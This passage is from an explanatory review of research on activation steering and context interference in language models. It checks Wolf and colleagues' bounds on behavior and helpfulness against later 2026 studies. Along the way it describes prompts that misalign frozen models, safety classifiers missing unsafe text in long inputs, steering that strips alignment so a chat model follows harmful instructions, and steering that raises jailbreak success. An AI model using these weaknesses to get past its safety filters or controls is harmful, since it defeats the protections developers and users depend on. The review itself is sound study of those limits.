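Ball and colleagues prove these results by constructing special models, so the theorems do not show that every model has such prompts. The theorems do rule out a fast filter that works for all models without access to their internals. Assuming a fast filter is realistic, since developers usually choose filters much smaller than the models they protect. In practice, existing filters also work less well on long inputs. In the tests for *LongGuard* (2026), the share of unsafe text that safety classifiers caught was about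 50 percentage points lower on average for very long inputs than for short ones.

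## What steering costs, and why combined tasks are harder

After proving that prompts can misalign frozen models, Wolf and colleagues analyzed steering, one way to control a model while it runs.

### How steering works

A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal representations. To find one, Wolf and colleagues used representation engineering, a method from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and co-authors. They built 128 pairs of texts that differ in one behavior, such as a reply that endorses a racist statement and a reply that rejects it. They ran both texts in each pair through the model and subtracted one set of representations from the other at each layer. They used the main direction in each layer's differences, the first principal component, as that layer's steering vector. Other researchers use the average difference instead.

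Steering adds the vectors to the model's representations at a chosen range of layers while the model runs. Each vector has length 1 and is multiplied by the steering coefficient r. At r = 0 the model is unchanged, and a negative r steers it in the opposite direction from a positive r.

### A lower bound on behavior

The first theorem in the steering paper covers single-token answers, each either good (+1) or bad (−1). The added vectors shift the last hidden representation and therefore every logit. Wolf and co-authors assume that a flat boundary separates good answers from bad ones (linear separability) and that steering pushes toward the good side. Under these assumptions, steering widens the gap between the logit of any good answer and that of any bad one by at least Δλr. λ is how far the last representation moves per unit of r, and Δ is the smallest gap between the two groups along the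 direction of that movement.

If B₀ is the behavior expectation without steering, the theorem states that

B ≥ tanh(Δλr + artanh B₀).

The function tanh rises from −1 to +1 in an S-shaped curve, and artanh is its inverse. With B₀ = −0.5, Δλ = 0.5 and r = 2.5, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.6.

However, the proof in the paper's appendix supports only Δλr/2, not Δλr. A score of −0.5 means 25% of answers are good, or odds of 1 to 3. Widening every gap by 1.25 multiplies those odds by e^1.25, or about 3.5. Then 54% of answers are good, for a score of 0.08. Reaching 0.6 takes a coefficient of 5. The curve keeps its shape, with a nearly straight rise in the middle, but steering has to be twice as strong to reach the same score.

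### An upper bound on helpfulness

Helpfulness here is the probability that the model gives the correct answer to a query. A vector for racism has no obvious reason to favor the right answer to a question about genetics. Wolf and co-authors therefore assume that on unrelated questions, steering adds random noise to the logits of the likeliest tokens. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, the probability with steering is at most

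P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × a × (1 + k²r²/2)).

The constant k measures the strength of the noise per unit of r. The constant a, which is at most 1/2, reflects how evenly the wrong answers divide between those that become more likely relative to the right answer and those that become less likely. The bound can fail when all the wrong answers are in one group. With ten likely tokens, the bound holds with a probability of at least 80%.

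With P₀ = 0.9, a = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the upper bound is 0.95 at r = 0, 0.91 at r = 2.5 and 0.57 at r = 10. The first two values are above 0.9, the model's helpfulness before steering, so the theorem does not prove any loss at r = 2.5. Because a is at most 1/2, the bound cannot drop below P₀ until r exceeds √2/k, which is about 2.8 in this example.

Wolf and co-authors conclude that behavior improves linearly with the amount of steering, r, while helpfulness falls with r², so a small amount of steering should improve behavior more than it reduces helpfulness. But this compares a lower bound on behavior with an upper bound on helpfulness. Neither theorem limits how much a small amount of steering can reduce helpfulness.

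The noise assumption gives some reason to expect a small loss on average. If the noise is as likely to favor the right answer as a wrong one, small gains on some questions cancel small losses on others, and the remaining loss grows with r². On a single question, the change can still be proportional to r.

### Tests on Llama 2

Wolf and co-authors steered the pretrained Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and steered its RLHF-tuned chat version toward them. They scored each model on how many of 100 harmful instructions it followed and how many of 100 racist statements it agreed with. In all four cases, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to turn the score from negative to positive, where positive means the behavior the vector promotes. The chat model then complied with most of the harmful instructions, so steering can remove alignment as well as add it.

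The curves resembled the predicted tanh shape. But in the harmfulness test, the software always picked the most likely token, so the model's response to any one instruction flipped abruptly at some coefficient. As Wolf and co-authors acknowledge, the smooth curve came from averaging over instructions whose responses flipped at different coefficients. The smooth curve therefore does not test the formula for a single query.

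Fitting the formula to the scores gave values of Δλ between 0.5 and 3, but measuring the logits directly gave only 0.1 to 0.4. With the measured values and a starting score of −0.5, the corrected formula guarantees a score of only −0.40 to −0.05 at r = 2.5, and steering did better than that. Even these guarantees are too high, because the measurement used the average gap between good and bad answers, while the theorem requires the smallest.

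To measure how much steering reduces performance, Wolf and co-authors gave the steered models questions on international law, medical genetics and high school computer science from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The probability of the correct answer peaked near a steering coefficient of r = 0 and fell along a roughly parabolic curve. The loss at r = 2.5 was modest. At large coefficients, the average probability approached 25%, the rate for guessing among four answers. The chat model's scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, also peaked near r = 0.

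Wolf and co-authors checked the noise assumption on the ten most likely tokens for each MMLU question. The changes in these tokens' logits, relative to the correct answer's logit, were roughly normally distributed, and the spread of the changes grew in proportion to r.

### Does steering give a guarantee that prompting cannot?

Wolf and co-authors present the theorem on behavior as a guarantee of alignment. They argue that a large enough coefficient produces a good answer under any attack, and they say no method can offer such a guarantee without altering the model while it runs.

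If the developer can choose r after seeing the prompt, some coefficient works for each prompt, as long as the assumptions hold. But the developer usually sets r first. With Δλ = 0.5, raising a score of −0.5 to 0.9 takes a coefficient of about 8.1. Suppose an attacker then finds a prompt that cuts the unsteered model's chance of a good answer to one in a million. At r = 8.1, the guaranteed score is only −0.9999, and getting back to 0.9 takes a coefficient of about 33.5. The paper's formula for a sufficient coefficient doesn't show how the required value depends on the prompt, because it uses an upper limit on the starting score instead of the starting score itself.

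The guarantee is therefore compatible with the theorem on misaligning prompts. In the earlier example with β = 5, each sentence of the attack multiplied the odds of the ill-behaved component by about 148. Offsetting one more sentence would require raising r by 10.

The earlier theorem on misaligning prompts may also apply to a model steered at a fixed strength. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the constants it adds to its output. A model with a fixed steering vector is therefore a frozen model with slightly different parameters. If its distribution meets the theorem's conditions, some prompt can misalign it too.

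In an appendix, Wolf and co-authors allow a few bad answers to lie on the good side of the boundary. Steering makes those answers more likely too, so the guarantee holds only up to a maximum coefficient. Suppose such an answer starts out a million times less likely than the good ones, and its probability relative to theirs grows by a factor of e per unit of r. It becomes as likely as they are at a coefficient of about 14, well short of 33.5.

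The theorem also assumes that the last representation changes in proportion to r, which Wolf and co-authors observed only for small coefficients. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the output stops depending on the prompt as the coefficient grows. A model steered strongly enough toward joy favors words such as "happiness" and "laughter" whatever the question. Extreme steering can therefore defeat any attack if the favored words are harmless, but it also makes the model unresponsive to legitimate questions.

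### Later evidence on steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues later found similar curves. They proved that in a simplified, perfectly trained model, the error in predicting the next token rises with the square of the coefficient near zero. Perfect training puts the model at the lowest point of its error curve, where the curve is almost flat. Because this result describes the error itself, it supports the claim that weak steering does little harm, which an upper bound on helpfulness cannot establish. In tests on eleven language models, the error rose slowly at first and leveled off at large coefficients. They call their work the first theoretical analysis of steering strength and do not cite Wolf's paper, which came out two years earlier.

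Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The log odds of the promoted behavior rose linearly for small steering coefficients and then flattened, while the models' ability to produce coherent, relevant text was greatest when the coefficient was near zero. Xu and colleagues explain the decline under stronger steering differently from Wolf. They argue that strong steering pushes representations out of the region they occupy on ordinary inputs, so the later layers can no longer process them reliably.

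The side effects also appear to be systematic. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward each of about 50 behaviors and measured the effects on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviors they tested showed a significant side effect. The median one moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. One pattern, a shift between long, explanatory answers and short ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

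These results limit what Wolf's assumption can predict, but they do not refute it, because it concerns right and wrong answers to unrelated factual questions. A vector can systematically change a model's caution, answer length or refusals even when its effect on a genetics question looks like noise.

Steering sometimes makes a model less safe while having very little effect on its knowledge. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a 2026 paper, steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on the trivia questions in TriviaQA by less than 5%, but the same vectors made jailbreaks more successful.

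Stronger steering also does not always produce more of the intended behavior. In the tests for *Model vs. User* (2026), raising the steering coefficient from 4 to 5 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model barely changed one measured shift in values, from −0.33 to −0.35, but reduced the text's coherence score from 28.5 to 11.6.

The effect of steering also varies between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which some inputs responded strongly to a vector while others did not respond or moved the wrong way. Vectors often worked poorly on slightly reworded prompts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that success depends on the concept, the dataset and the layer. This variation is a serious problem for the guarantee, which requires good and bad answers to separate on every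 prompt, including those an attacker designs.

### From one noisy token to a whole program

Wolf and co-authors extended their helpfulness bound to longer answers, but they can guarantee only that it holds with at least a certain probability, which shrinks as the answer grows. With ten likely tokens at each step, that probability falls to zero once the answer has five tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the HumanEval results, which involve longer answers.

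In the code composition paper, Wolf and colleagues found a better way to add up noise over a long answer. The noise in this paper comes from the context instead of a steering vector. When a model solves two unrelated problems together, each problem affects the representations that the model uses to solve the other. Wolf and colleagues treat these effects as random noise in the logits.

They measure difficulty by generation complexity, the expected number of samples needed to get one correct solution:

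N(P, x) = 1 / (probability that model P solves problem x).

A model that solves each of two problems 20% of the time has a generation complexity of 5 for each. If separate copies of the model solve one problem each, both solutions are correct in 1 of 25 attempts on average. The comparison multiplies the two complexities because it assumes the developer can test only the finished program. If the developer could test each part separately, they would need ten samples in total on average.

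Random noise reduces accuracy because when a model is already confident in the correct token, the token's probability can fall further than it can rise. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 90%. Noise that shifts its logit by 2 relative to the alternatives either raises the probability to 98.5% or lowers it to 55%. If both directions are equally likely, the logarithm of the probability falls by about 0.2 on average. These losses add up over many tokens, so the chance of a correct program shrinks exponentially with its length.

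The theorem turns this into a lower bound for a problem x made up of x₁ and x₂:

N(P, x) ≥ N(P, x₁) × N(P, x₂) × e^(D(L₁ + L₂)/4).

L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the shortest correct solutions in tokens, and D is the minimum average loss per token, about 0.2 in the example. The theorem assumes that the noise is symmetric and bounded, and that the model never gives the correct token a probability close to 0 or 1. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent across tokens.

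The bound holds with high probability only if the program is long and has few correct versions. For it to hold with 90% probability, a 1,600-token program can have at most about 300 correct versions, using the constants that Wolf and co-authors estimate. But ten variables with two possible names each allow 1,024 versions. The theorem shows how an exponential gap could arise, but most real programs probably don't meet its conditions.

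### Tests on pairs of coding problems

To test the prediction, Wolf and co-authors joined pairs of problems from HumanEval and from Code Contests, a harder set of competition problems. In one version, the model had to write two functions and print the product of their outputs. They used 50 combined problems in each experiment and drew 200 solutions to each problem. They divided the generation complexity of the combined problem by the product of the complexities of the two separate problems.

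| Model | Task | Samples needed, relative to separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HumanEval pairs | about 2 times in most cases, up to 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | Code Contests pairs | at least 5 times in most cases, up to 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | Code Contests pairs | about 2 times in most cases, up to 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | two of four Code Contests problems | at least 5 times in most cases |

Mistral 7B also did worse on combined problems, but the paper is inconsistent about how much worse. The text reports that combined problems typically needed 10 times as many samples, while the figure caption reports twice as many in most cases and 10 times as many in some.

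The four-problem test is the most direct evidence that irrelevant text does harm. Llama 3 70B had to solve only two of the problems, but the other two stayed in the prompt, and the gap grew.

These ratios are rough. Wolf and co-authors put the success rate on combined problems at about 1 in 200, so 200 samples would often contain only one or two correct programs. The combined task also includes extra work that the separate copies did not have to do, such as reading two sets of inputs in order, so some of the gap may come from that work rather than from noise.

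Wolf and co-authors also measured the probability that Llama 3 8B gave to the benchmarks' own solutions. The advantage of separate contexts grew by a factor of e about every 20 tokens. Over 400 tokens, that rate would multiply the number of samples needed by almost 500 million, but the sampling tests found factors of 20 or less. Part of the difference may come from the sampling software, which always picks a token whose probability exceeds 95%, so errors can occur only at less certain tokens. The probability measurements support the claim that the gap grows with length, but the rate they found does not apply to programs the model writes itself.

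Earlier studies found that models retrieve information less reliably from long contexts, and the more recent *LongGuard* tests found a similar weakness in safety classifiers. Wolf and co-authors argue that even a short context can cause trouble if it mixes code for different purposes. Their experiments cover three models from 2024, so they do not show how large the gap is for newer ones.

Wolf and co-authors recommend dividing a large problem among several agents, each a copy of the model with its own context. But they calculated the agents' success rate by multiplying the rates for separate problems, without running a system in which agents had to combine their work. A real system also has to keep the agents' code consistent, a problem they leave for future work.
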